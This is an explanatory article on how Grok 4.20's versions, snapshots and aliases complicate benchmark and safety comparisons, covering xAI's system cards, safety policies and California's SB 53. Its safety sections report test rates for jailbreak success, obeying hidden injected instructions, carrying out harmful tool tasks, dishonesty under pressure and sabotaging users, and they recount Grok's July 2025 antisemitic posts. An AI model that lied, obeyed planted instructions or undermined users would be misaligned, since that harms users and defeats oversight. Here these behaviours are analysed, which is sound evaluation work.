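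He planned to give some Grok Bot users access later that week, then refine the model for one or two more weeks. That period ended without a general release. On 29 November, *xAI Weekly* (2026), a blog by the consultancy Big Hat Group, relayed reports that several variants of Grok 4.8 were in testing through Grok Bot. xAI had not published a price, test results or a model name that developers could use to request it. Some people may therefore have already received answers from Grok 4.8 without public notes on what had changed.

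The launch is rumoured for 9 December, based on a teaser image on X with a faint "9" in one corner, which the person who posted it read as a date. Schock found no independent support for the date and no confirmation from the company. Musk was unusually modest in his comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, calling Grok 4.8 "Not as good" and saying that Grok 5 should surpass it.

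## What independent tests show about changes between versions

Artificial Analysis, a testing company, published scores for two versions of Grok 4.20, and Arena, a website where people vote on answers from competing models, ranked several others. Neither compared the app before and after Beta 2, so their results don't show whether that update improved it.

### Why the version has to stay fixed

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in March and 84 of the same 100 in April. The gain could come from new weights, another change to the chatbot, more lenient grading or luck. To attribute the gain to the update, a tester has to keep everything else the same and know which version answered each time.

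Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* that the names developers use to request a model "do not ensure fixed model weights". They give the example of the Chinese company Xiaomi, which released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version less prone to repeating itself. Tests run under that name on 24 and 26 September would therefore have used different models.

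### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a model version fixed under a dated name. An alias is a name that the developer can redirect to a newer version. According to xAI's developer page *Models*, a plain name such as `grok-4.20` points to the latest stable version, and a name ending in `-latest` points to the newest version. A dated name points to one specific release, which "will not be updated".

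xAI recommends the aliases to most developers because they bring new features automatically. That is convenient for an app and bad for a test. The French company Mistral has a similar system, and Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* warns that an alias may expose developers to "silent updates in model behavior and pricing".

Four sorts of name are in use for Grok 4.20:

| Name | What it refers to | Can it change? |
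|---|---|---|
| Beta, Beta 2 | The model and the software around it in the app | Yes, at any time |
| `grok-4.20-0309-reasoning` | A snapshot for developers, dated 9 March 2026 | No, under xAI's policy |
| `grok-4.20`, `grok-4.20-reasoning-latest` | Aliases that lead to the 0309 snapshot | Yes |
| "0309 v2" | Artificial Analysis's label for a later version | It is a label for test results |

The non-reasoning and multi-agent versions also have 0309 snapshots. The date in the names is six days after Beta 2, so the snapshots could include any changes xAI made to the weights for Beta 2, but xAI has not confirmed this.

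Dated model names are less stable than the policy implies. xAI's page for Grok 4.20 lists fifteen aliases for the reasoning snapshot, and two of them contain the date 0304, the day after Beta 2 was released. If a separate build from 4 March once existed, developers who request it now get the 0309 model.

The retirement of older models had a larger effect. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, requests for `grok-4-0709`, the dated snapshot of Grok 4, have gone to Grok 4.3 with low reasoning effort since that day. Developers did not have to change their code, so a tester who repeated an old Grok 4 test in June would have got scores for Grok 4.3, possibly without noticing. The redirect also makes Musk's tenfold forecast harder to check, because `grok-4-0709` no longer leads to Grok 4.

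For each language model, the API returns a version number, a creation time and a "fingerprint", which xAI's *Models* reference defines as identifying the system configuration that hosts the model. Testers who save these with every result can check later whether any of them changed. A new fingerprint would show that xAI had altered something in the system, though not necessarily the weights.

### What "0309 v2" was

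Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.20 0309 v2* dates v2 to 7 April 2026, four weeks after developers first got access to the model. That week previously had no recorded update, so on the loosest reading of Musk's promise, six of the nine weeks before Grok 4.3 now have one. There is no evidence that v2 reached app users.

Artificial Analysis doesn't explain what changed, and xAI's release notes for developers have no entry for it. Google Cloud released the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 on the same day, 7 April, and the reasoning version a week later, both as finished products. In March, according to gu-log, Artificial Analysis had called the model "Grok 4.20 Beta 0309". So v2 may be the version that xAI completed for general release, but the shared date and the dropped "Beta" are weak evidence for this.

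Developers who use the 0309 name today very probably get v2. Artificial Analysis still measures v2 through xAI's own API, where the only Grok 4.20 reasoning model listed is `grok-4.20-0309-reasoning`. Unless the v2 label is wrong, that name must lead to v2. One of its aliases ends in "gv2", which could stand for a second version, but xAI doesn't explain it.

On 7 April, xAI may have replaced the model behind the existing name, which would have switched every developer using the snapshot to v2 without their asking, contrary to the alias policy. Or xAI may have offered v2 under a new name and merged the two later. The first seems more likely, because Artificial Analysis would presumably have used a new name if xAI had supplied one, instead of adding "v2" to the old date.

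The model's token limit and prices have changed under the same name. In March it accepted up to 2 million tokens and cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. xAI now lists a limit of 1 million tokens and prices of $1.25 and $2.50. A lower limit can come from the computers that run the model, so it doesn't prove that the weights are new. But a test that needs more than 1 million tokens might no longer run on the snapshot with the same name.

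### Three tests and one index

Artificial Analysis runs many tests, and three of them bear on what xAI promised for Grok 4.20.

**IFBench** measures how well a model follows instructions. Each question has constraints that a program can check, such as using a certain word an exact number of times. The current setup in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* has 294 questions, and the model attempts each one five times.

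**τ²-Bench Telecom** measures how well a model handles customer support. The tested model plays an agent at a phone company, and another model plays a customer with a problem, such as mobile data that doesn't work. The agent can look up the account, but only the customer can change settings on the phone, so the agent must use its own tools well and give the customer good directions.

**AA-Omniscience** measures factual knowledge and the willingness to admit ignorance. Its current version has 3,000 questions, which the model answers without a search tool. It may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis reports accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, separately from the hallucination rate:

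hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + declined answers)

Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly and 11 wrongly, and declines 39. Its accuracy is 50 percent. Of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, it answered 11 wrongly, so its hallucination rate is 22 percent. Artificial Analysis often reports the non-hallucination rate instead, which here is 78 percent.

In this example, only 11 of 100 questions got a wrong answer, even though the hallucination rate is 22 percent. Another model might answer 90 correctly and 6 wrongly, and decline 4. It would make fewer errors and answer far more questions correctly, yet its hallucination rate would be 60 percent, because the rate counts only the 10 questions it didn't answer correctly, and it got 6 of those wrong instead of declining them. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero.

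The measure also differs from the one used for Grok 4.1's 4.22 percent rate, so comparing the two results can't show whether Grok 4.20 became more or less truthful.

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores from several tests. It is useful for a rough ranking, but a gain on one test can hide a loss on another.

### The two sets of scores

The first 0309 version scored 48 on the Intelligence Index with reasoning turned on. The Decoder reported that this was nine points below Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and six points above Grok 4, the model in Musk's forecast. An increase from about 42 to 48 is real progress, but it is hard to describe as an order of magnitude.

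The model did much better at avoiding false answers. Its hallucination rate of 22 percent was the lowest that Artificial Analysis had recorded at the time.

The site LLMBase copies scores from Artificial Analysis and has separate pages for the two versions. The table compares LLMBase's *Grok 4.20 0309 (Reasoning)* with LLMBase's *Grok 4.20 0309 v2 (Reasoning)*:

| Test | First version | v2 | Change in points |
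|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 48.5 | 49.3 | +0.8 |
| IFBench, instructions | 82.9% | 81.2% | −1.7 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom, customer support | 96.5% | 93.0% | −3.5 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 88.5% | 91.1% | +2.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.0% | 32.2% | +2.2 |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 44.7% | 45.6% | +0.9 |
| LCR, reasoning over long documents | 59.0% | 58.0% | −1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard, computer tasks | 40.9% | 37.9% | −3.0 |

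Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) supports two of the v2 figures. It gives v2's IFBench score as 81 percent and describes Grok 4.3's 98 percent on τ²-Bench as a five-point gain over v2, which puts v2 at 93 percent.

v2 scored higher on three of the seven individual tests and lower on four. It improved on questions that call for scientific knowledge and declined on following instructions and on the two tests that involve carrying out tasks step by step. If these differences are real, v2 is a modest trade and not a general improvement. The index rose all the same.

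The non-reasoning version's scores barely changed. Its index score fell from 29.7, in Design for Online's *Grok 4.20 0309 (Non-reasoning)* (2026), to 29.0, in LLMBase's *Grok 4.20 0309 v2 (Non-reasoning)*, and its GPQA score fell from 78.5 to 77.6 percent.

Turning reasoning off changed scores far more than switching versions did. Without reasoning, v2's score fell from 81.2 to 49.3 percent on IFBench and from 93.0 to 59.9 percent on τ²-Bench. Anyone who tested Grok with reasoning in March and without it in April would have concluded that it had become much worse at following instructions, although the change between versions was less than two points.

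### How much could be chance

The same model can get different scores on the same test. Artificial Analysis generally runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each word. A model may therefore meet a constraint on one attempt and miss it on the next.

For IFBench, a rough calculation is possible. With 294 questions and five attempts at each, there are 1,470 attempts per version. If they were all independent, the 95 percent margin for a difference between two scores p₁ and p₂ would be:

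margin = 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ 1,470]

The score fell 1.7 points, from 0.829 to 0.812. The margin of error is about 2.8 points, so chance alone could explain the fall. The true margin for repeating the same test is probably smaller, because a model gets some questions right every time and others wrong every time. A slight decline is therefore possible, but these results don't establish it.

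The fall on τ²-Bench is harder to distinguish from chance. The published percentages fit a test with 114 tasks, of which the first version completed 110 and v2 completed 106. If each model attempted every task once, the margin of error would be nearly 6 points, well above the 3.5-point gap. With three attempts at each task, it would be about 3.3 points, just below the gap. The simulated customer adds more variation because it may explain its problem more clearly to one agent than to another.

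With seven tests, one or two differences near the edge of the margin of error are not surprising. The safest reading is that v2 performed about as well as its predecessor, perhaps with slightly more knowledge and slightly less skill at multi-step tasks. That would fit either new weights or a change in how xAI ran the same ones.

### Knowing more and guessing more

The difference between v2 and Grok 4.3 is large enough to be informative. Grok 4.3's accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 8 points higher, but its non-hallucination rate was 8 points lower. When it didn't have the correct answer, it was more likely than v2 to guess instead of declining to answer.

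Artificial Analysis did not give v2's hallucination rate in that comparison. It said v2 still had the lowest rate of any model, which suggests the rate was no higher than the first version's 22 percent.

In the earlier example, the model gave 50 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and declined 39 questions. If its accuracy rose by 8 points and its hallucination rate also rose by 8 points, from 22 to 30 percent, it would answer 58 questions correctly. Of the other 42, it would answer about 13 wrongly and decline 29. The hallucination rate would be more than a third higher, but the model would give only about two more wrong answers, along with eight more right ones.

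Many people would accept that trade-off. Someone looking up the dose of a medicine might not, because they would turn to a better source after a refusal but not after a confident error. Whether Grok 4.3 was more truthful than Grok 4.20 depends on which side of the trade-off matters more, and a promise of "fewer hallucinations" in a release note would not settle it.

Chance is unlikely to explain the results. On a test with 3,000 questions, the margin of error is about 2.5 points for a difference in accuracy and a little over 3 points for a difference between the hallucination rates in this example.

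On the other two tests, Grok 4.3 matched v2's 81 percent on IFBench and beat it by five points on τ²-Bench, scoring 98 percent. The first 0309 version had already scored 96.5 percent on τ²-Bench, so most of the five-point gain reversed an apparent drop in v2.

### When the test changes too

All these scores are historical. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.20 0309 v2 (Reasoning)* now gives the model an estimated 26 on a later Intelligence Index, down from 49 in April and slightly below the median of 28 for models at a similar price. Artificial Analysis had replaced the tests in the index with harder ones, so the drop does not mean that the model got worse.

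None of the seven tests in the table counts towards the current index in the same form. Artificial Analysis has moved IFBench outside the index and replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Testing companies have good reason to make such changes, because a test leaves little room to measure progress once a model completes 98 percent of the tasks. But anyone who compares an old score with a new one has to check the version of the model and that both scores come from the same version of the test.

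Grok 4.20 is no longer xAI's leading model. Artificial Analysis marks v2 as deprecated and measures it less often. xAI has recommended Grok 4.7 for code and everything else since 21 September 2026.

### Votes from before and after Beta 2

Arena provides the closest thing to a test before and after 3 March. A visitor enters a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores on the Elo scale.

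Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that `grok-4.20-beta1` joined the text rankings on 25 February, six days before the Beta 2 release. Arena never listed a model called Beta 2, and its next Grok 4.20 entry, `grok-4.20-beta-0309-reasoning`, followed on 16 March.

CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of the rankings from March, gives these scores, with 95 percent margins:

| Model | Score | Votes |
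|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 Beta 1 | 1,492 ± 7 | 7,400 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta, reasoning | 1,481 ± 9 | 4,500 |
| Grok 4.1, thinking | 1,472 ± 4 | 44,000 |

The later version of Grok 4.20 scored 11 points lower than Beta 1, which on this scale means people would prefer Beta 1 in about 51.6 percent of direct comparisons. The combined margin of error is about 11 points, so the gap could be close to zero. The order had not changed by 8 April. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026), a list the Japanese bank compiled from Arena's data, put Beta 1 fourth, the reasoning version seventh and the multi-agent version ninth.

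The votes rule out a large improvement in general appeal between the February model and the March snapshot, at least in the form that Arena tested. They don't show that Beta 2 made Grok worse, because other differences could have affected the votes. CodeSOTA labels only the March snapshot as a thinking model, so the two probably also differed in how long they reasoned. Voters may also have preferred one style of answer.

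The gain over the previous generation was small as well. Beta 1 led Grok 4.1 by 20 points, which means people would be expected to prefer it about 53 percent of the time. Grok 4.1's win rate over its predecessor in the silent rollout was equivalent to a lead of about 106 points, though that comparison involved different users and prompts.

Arena's model names can be misleading. Its monthly summary, *March 2026* (2026), lists "Grok 4.20 Beta Reasoning" seventh in the text rankings in one place and eleventh in another. The eleventh-place entry is probably about the multi-agent version, because it also gives positions for search and vision, and that version joined the text, search and vision rankings on 31 March.

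Arena's scores can also move without any change to a model. In May, Arena began counting votes from an experiment that turned some ordinary chats into contests between two models, and it planned to add votes from as far back as March. Those chats had longer and harder prompts on average, and more of them involved coding and instruction following. A Grok 4.20 score retrieved in June may therefore differ from the March score for the same model.

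### What is missing for Beta 2

No known test gave the app the same questions before and after 3 March. Developers got access to Grok 4.20 through xAI's API only on 10 March, so Artificial Analysis could not have used the API to run such a test. Its first scores are for a model from after Beta 2, and comparing them with v2's scores measures a change in April.

The tests also cover little of what xAI listed:

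| Beta 2 change | Closest test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | IFBench | The app's system prompt and long everyday conversations |
| Capability hallucinations | None of the three | False claims about the model's own tools |
| Scientific text in LaTeX | GPQA | Whether a formula displays properly |
| Triggering of image search | None | Needless and missed searches |
| Several images in one answer | None | The app's display code |

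The word "hallucination" appears in both AA-Omniscience's results and xAI's release note, which makes this test the easiest to misuse here, but it measures only factual hallucinations. τ²-Bench is closer to the kind in the note, since an agent that misunderstood its tools would fail some tasks. However, a single pass rate does not separate that mistake from a wrong diagnosis or a badly worded instruction to the customer.

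GPQA has a similar limit, since a model can choose the right answer to a physics question and still write an equation that the app cannot display. An equation can also display properly and be wrong, as with the misplaced brace that produced a false formula for kinetic energy.

To test Beta 2 usefully, someone would have had to run a few hundred saved prompts in the app in February, then repeat them after the update with the same account and settings. Half the prompts might have asked for things Grok could do and half for things it couldn't, with screenshots to catch faults in equations and images. This can no longer be done through the API, because the earliest dated name xAI has for Grok 4.20 is from 4 March, and it now leads to the 0309 model.

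## Safety testing of a model that keeps changing

A safety test measures how often a chatbot does something harmful, such as helping with a weapon or lying under pressure. The result applies to the version the testers used. In ordinary software, a public warning about a security flaw lists the affected version numbers, so anyone can check whether their copy has the flaw. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that people who use an AI model over the internet can't make that check. The model's name stays the same when the developer changes its weights, prompt or filters.

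The fingerprints that some developers return with each answer help only a little. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of OpenAI's fingerprint across six model names over two months. None of the names, including those of dated snapshots, was stable enough to identify one system.

This became a practical problem for xAI in late December 2025, when reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded that xAI fix the problem. Ristea and Mavroudis say it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI released as the fix.

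### How an update can change safety

An update made for reasons unrelated to safety can still affect it, because the same weights produce refusals, medical advice and everything else. In an example in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), fine-tuning lowered the rate at which a model recommended urgent medical care from 29.0 to 10.8 percent. Patching the model's internal values at a single layer raised the rate to 22.6 percent, which suggests that much of the change depended on that layer.

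xAI's own results include gains and losses from the same update. Grok 4.6 belongs to the same model family as Grok 4.5 but had a longer period of supplemental training, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) compares the two:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 1.10% | 0.93% | Better |
| Standard jailbreaks that worked | 0.73% | 0.04% | Better |
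| StrongREJECT jailbreaks that worked | 1.5% | 3.9% | Worse |
| Failures in conversations about self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% | Worse |
| Dishonest answers under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% | Worse |
| Dangerous biology requests refused | 97.9% | 100.0% | Better |

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards. Grok 4.6 resisted one collection of jailbreaks better than its predecessor did and another collection worse, so a tester who used only one would have missed either the improvement or the decline. xAI does not say how many prompts these results are based on, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

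The update was also much larger than a weekly fix. It shows that an update can make a model safer in some ways and less safe in others, but not how much a typical week's training would change the model's safety.

### The Grok 4.20 system card

xAI's safety document for Grok 4.20 carries the date 7 April 2026, 49 days after the public beta opened. That date alone doesn't make it late. The document has no list of revisions, so it could be a first edition or a replacement for an earlier one. xAI does have a history here, as Fortune (2025) reported that Grok 4 came out in July 2025 without a system card. A card for that model followed, because xAI reused one of its tests for Grok 4.20.

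xAI trained Grok 4.20 first on public data, data from other companies and data of its own, then on material chosen to improve particular skills. The supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that came next included safety training. The model practised reasoning about xAI's refusal policy, and xAI then trained it on both harmful and harmless requests so that it would learn where to draw the line. Another AI model looked for behaviour such as deception and lowered the score of answers that contained it.

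These are the main safety results for the single-agent version. Lower is better in every row:

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered | – | – | 0% |
| The same, with a jailbreak from the user | – | – | 1% |
| Harmful tasks carried out with tools (AgentHarm) | – | – | 30% |
| Hidden instructions obeyed (AgentDojo) | – | – | 33% |
| Dishonest answers under pressure (MASK) | 43% | – | 27% |
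| Cooperation with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Cooperation when the system prompt encourages misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| User's delusions validated | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Sabotage of the user | 23% | 22% | 14% |

Grok 4.20 refused almost every harmful request in an ordinary chat, but it was much easier to misuse when it had tools. AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out tasks such as fraud and harassment, and AgentDojo tests whether it will follow an attacker's instructions hidden in material it reads while doing something else. About a third of those attacks worked.

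Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse twice as often as Grok 4 when the system prompt encouraged it. xAI called this a side effect of better instruction following, which was also the first improvement listed in the Beta 2 release note. xAI does not say when the side effect appeared, so Beta 2 may not have caused it. But a developer who measured only instruction following would have seen an improvement and missed the increased cooperation with misuse. xAI suggests that better instruction following may also be one reason the model lied less on MASK.

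The four-agent version that xAI advertised to subscribers has fewer results. It has no honesty score because MASK replaces the system prompt, which interferes with the instructions each agent needs. xAI also tested whether the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam. The error was 0.19 for a single agent and 0.26 for several, so the agents' debate did not bring confidence closer to accuracy. Both errors were far below Grok 4's 0.58.

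xAI also measured knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. Grok 4.20 scored 54 percent on a test of practical virology, against 22 percent for human experts, and solved 53 percent of a set of hacking challenges, up from 43 percent for Grok 4. One sentence about these results is wrong. xAI writes that the model did worse than people on CloningScenarios, a test of planning genetic experiments, but the accompanying table gives the model 67 percent and people 60. The sentence would be true of Grok 4, which scored 45 percent, so xAI may have carried it over from an older document.

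### Which Grok 4.20 xAI tested

xAI does not mention the beta, Beta 2 or any dated snapshot in the card. It says that the results are for the "final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise stated", a checkpoint being a saved copy of the weights. Outside testers had an early snapshot instead. They examined its refusals and looked for deception, so their findings may not apply to the version that xAI finally released.

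The card's use of "final" is hard to interpret because the model was supposed to improve every week. The card has the same date as "0309 v2", the later version that Artificial Analysis tested. If v2 was the final checkpoint, xAI's results do not cover the versions people used in February and March. If the final checkpoint was the March snapshot, developers may have moved to v2 the day the card came out. Either way, the card can't be used to compare the app's safety before and after Beta 2.

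The Grok 4.6 card contains nearly the same sentence about the final checkpoint but is otherwise more informative. In it, xAI lists the products that offered the model and says that Grok's consumer apps would get it later. A changelog records that on 17 August, five days after the release, xAI corrected the results for self-harm, honesty and two other tests, but it does not give the old figures. The log covers only changes to the document, so a reader still could not use it to find out whether the model had changed.

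### xAI's rules for testing

The safety policy in force during the beta was xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December. Under this policy, xAI would review the model's test results and how well its safeguards worked before a release. The policy set two numerical limits. The share of restricted biology and chemistry questions the model answered had to stay below 1 in 20, and its rate of dishonesty on the MASK benchmark had to stay below 1 in 2.

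Grok 4.20 scored 27 percent, well within the honesty limit. For the other limit, xAI gave no rate in the card and wrote only that its filter refused "almost all" direct requests for restricted knowledge.

Fixed limits like these can stop a very bad release, but they are poor at detecting gradual decline. Grok's dishonesty rate could have risen from 27 to 49 percent over a series of weekly updates without any version failing. A rule that no version may be much worse than the last fully tested one would have caught this.

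A company may also fail to follow the limits it sets. In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, a 2025 article in The Information, Drew reported that xAI had released Grok Code Fast 1 in violation of a policy it had just published.

The December policy did not require xAI to repeat its tests after each change. It relied partly on monitoring Grok's public conversations on X and responding quickly to problems, which xAI described as an "accelerant" for finding and reducing risks. This works best for faults people can see, because the public can't report dangerous help that Grok gives in a private conversation.

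xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) replaced it on 30 June, after the Grok 4.20 betas. xAI now commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year and says that it "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model. This suits frequent updates better, although "may" leaves xAI free to skip them. The two numerical limits have gone.

Outsiders have to find such changes for themselves. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected five versions of xAI's policy and found that the company had published no account of any of the four revisions. Other companies published accounts but failed to clearly identify 64 percent of the important changes.

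### What California's law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). It applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so repeated updates could push a model past that threshold.

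A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside testers. A system card can serve as the report. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025).

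The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their safety policies how they decide when a modification is big enough to need a new report. xAI declared that its December policy complied with the law, but the policy contains no such explanation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California still has to decide how much detail these policies should contain.

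A typical weekly fix would probably not count. New code for displaying several images doesn't change the model. A system prompt edit changes the model's behaviour, but the law defines a frontier model by its training, so it is doubtful that the edit legally modifies the model. A short round of post-training does modify it, but the law is mainly about catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and better LaTeX has no obvious bearing on those. Training that weakened refusals about weapons or made the model much better at hacking would be more likely to count.

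The law is harder to apply to a long series of small updates because it does not specify which earlier version to compare each one with. Each update might not be substantial compared with the previous week's version, even if the tenth version differs a great deal from the one in the last report.

The dates do not prove that xAI broke the law over Grok 4.20. xAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train the model, so the model may fall below the law's threshold. The law also excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. Musk's request for critical feedback supports treating the beta as evaluation, but the fact that paying subscribers could use it for everyday purposes supports treating it as deployment. An earlier edition of the card, if one exists, would also change the timeline.

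### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok's worst known failure after an update came from a change outside the model. On 8 July 2025, its account on X posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to the software that prepared requests for the bot. For about 16 hours, outdated code had made Grok prone to echoing users' posts, including extremist ones. The instructions xAI held responsible told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI removed the code and redesigned that part of the system.

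This explanation comes from the company at fault, but it fits how suddenly the behaviour started and stopped. If it is right, the language model was the same before, during and after the incident. Someone testing the model through the API that day, without those instructions, might have found nothing wrong.

Fast changes both caused the fault and repaired it. Retraining the model would have taken longer and left the cause in place. But the posts had already spread widely, which the repair could not undo. When people later asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found jokes about the incident in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". In response, xAI changed the instructions again and published the details, according to a statement that Nolan (2025) quoted in the Fortune article about the missing system card.

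### The case for fast updates and the case for slow ones

Fast updates matter most when a fault is already harming people. New jailbreaks appear all the time, and a developer that updates twice a year could leave a known one unfixed for months.

Small updates are also easier to inspect. If an update combines ten changes and one of them causes a fault, staff can find it in at most four rounds by repeatedly testing half of the remaining changes. An update with only one change doesn't need this search. The halving method doesn't work if the fault comes from a combination of changes, as OpenAI believed had happened with GPT-4o, and ten changes form 45 possible pairs to check.

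The main argument for slower updates is that testing takes time. Outside experts may need weeks to examine a model, so a weekly schedule would replace it before they had finished. Finding rare failures requires very large samples, which take time to collect. Companies that build products on a model also want it to behave the same way next month, since a change that helps most people can break a product that depended on the old behaviour.

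Each release is also another chance to make a mistake. If every update had a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious fault, a developer making 50 updates a year would have a 39 percent chance of at least one, compared with 5 percent for a developer making five. This comparison overstates the relative risk of frequent updates if the five updates contain just as many changes in total, because each would then be riskier. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether faults come from the changes themselves, in which case splitting them up does little harm and makes repairs easier, or from hurried testing, which a weekly deadline makes worse.

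A developer can release different kinds of changes at different speeds. A repair to the display code needs only a quick check that everything still appears. A new system prompt also needs tests of refusals and honesty, as the July 2025 incident showed, but these can run in hours. New weights justify the full set of tests, and a developer could release new weights monthly while making smaller repairs every week.

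### Staged rollout and rollback

A staged rollout extends an A/B test in steps, from perhaps 1 percent of users to 10 percent, then half, then everyone. Staff stop the rollout if complaints, refusals or harmful answers exceed a limit set in advance.

If a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and an update causes a harmful answer in 1 of every 10,000, releasing the update to everyone would produce about 1,000 harmful answers on the first day. Releasing it to 1 percent of users would produce about ten, which is enough to reveal the problem if someone is monitoring the answers. A fault that occurs in one conversation in a million would appear only once every ten days at that stage, so a developer on a weekly schedule would probably move to the next stage before seeing it.

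Staged rollouts also make outside testing harder. Ristea and Mavroudis list them among the ordinary practices that can put different systems under one name. Two researchers could test "Grok 4.20" on the same afternoon and get different versions without knowing it, unless xAI attached a reliable version number to each answer.

To roll back to the previous version, the developer needs to have saved its system prompt, filters and tools as well as its weights, because the old weights combined with a new prompt could form a system that no one has tested.

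Rolling back an update also restores the old version's faults. If an update closes a dangerous jailbreak but causes the model to flatter its users, a rollback will stop the flattery and reopen the jailbreak. Releasing the two changes separately would let the developer withdraw one and keep the other.
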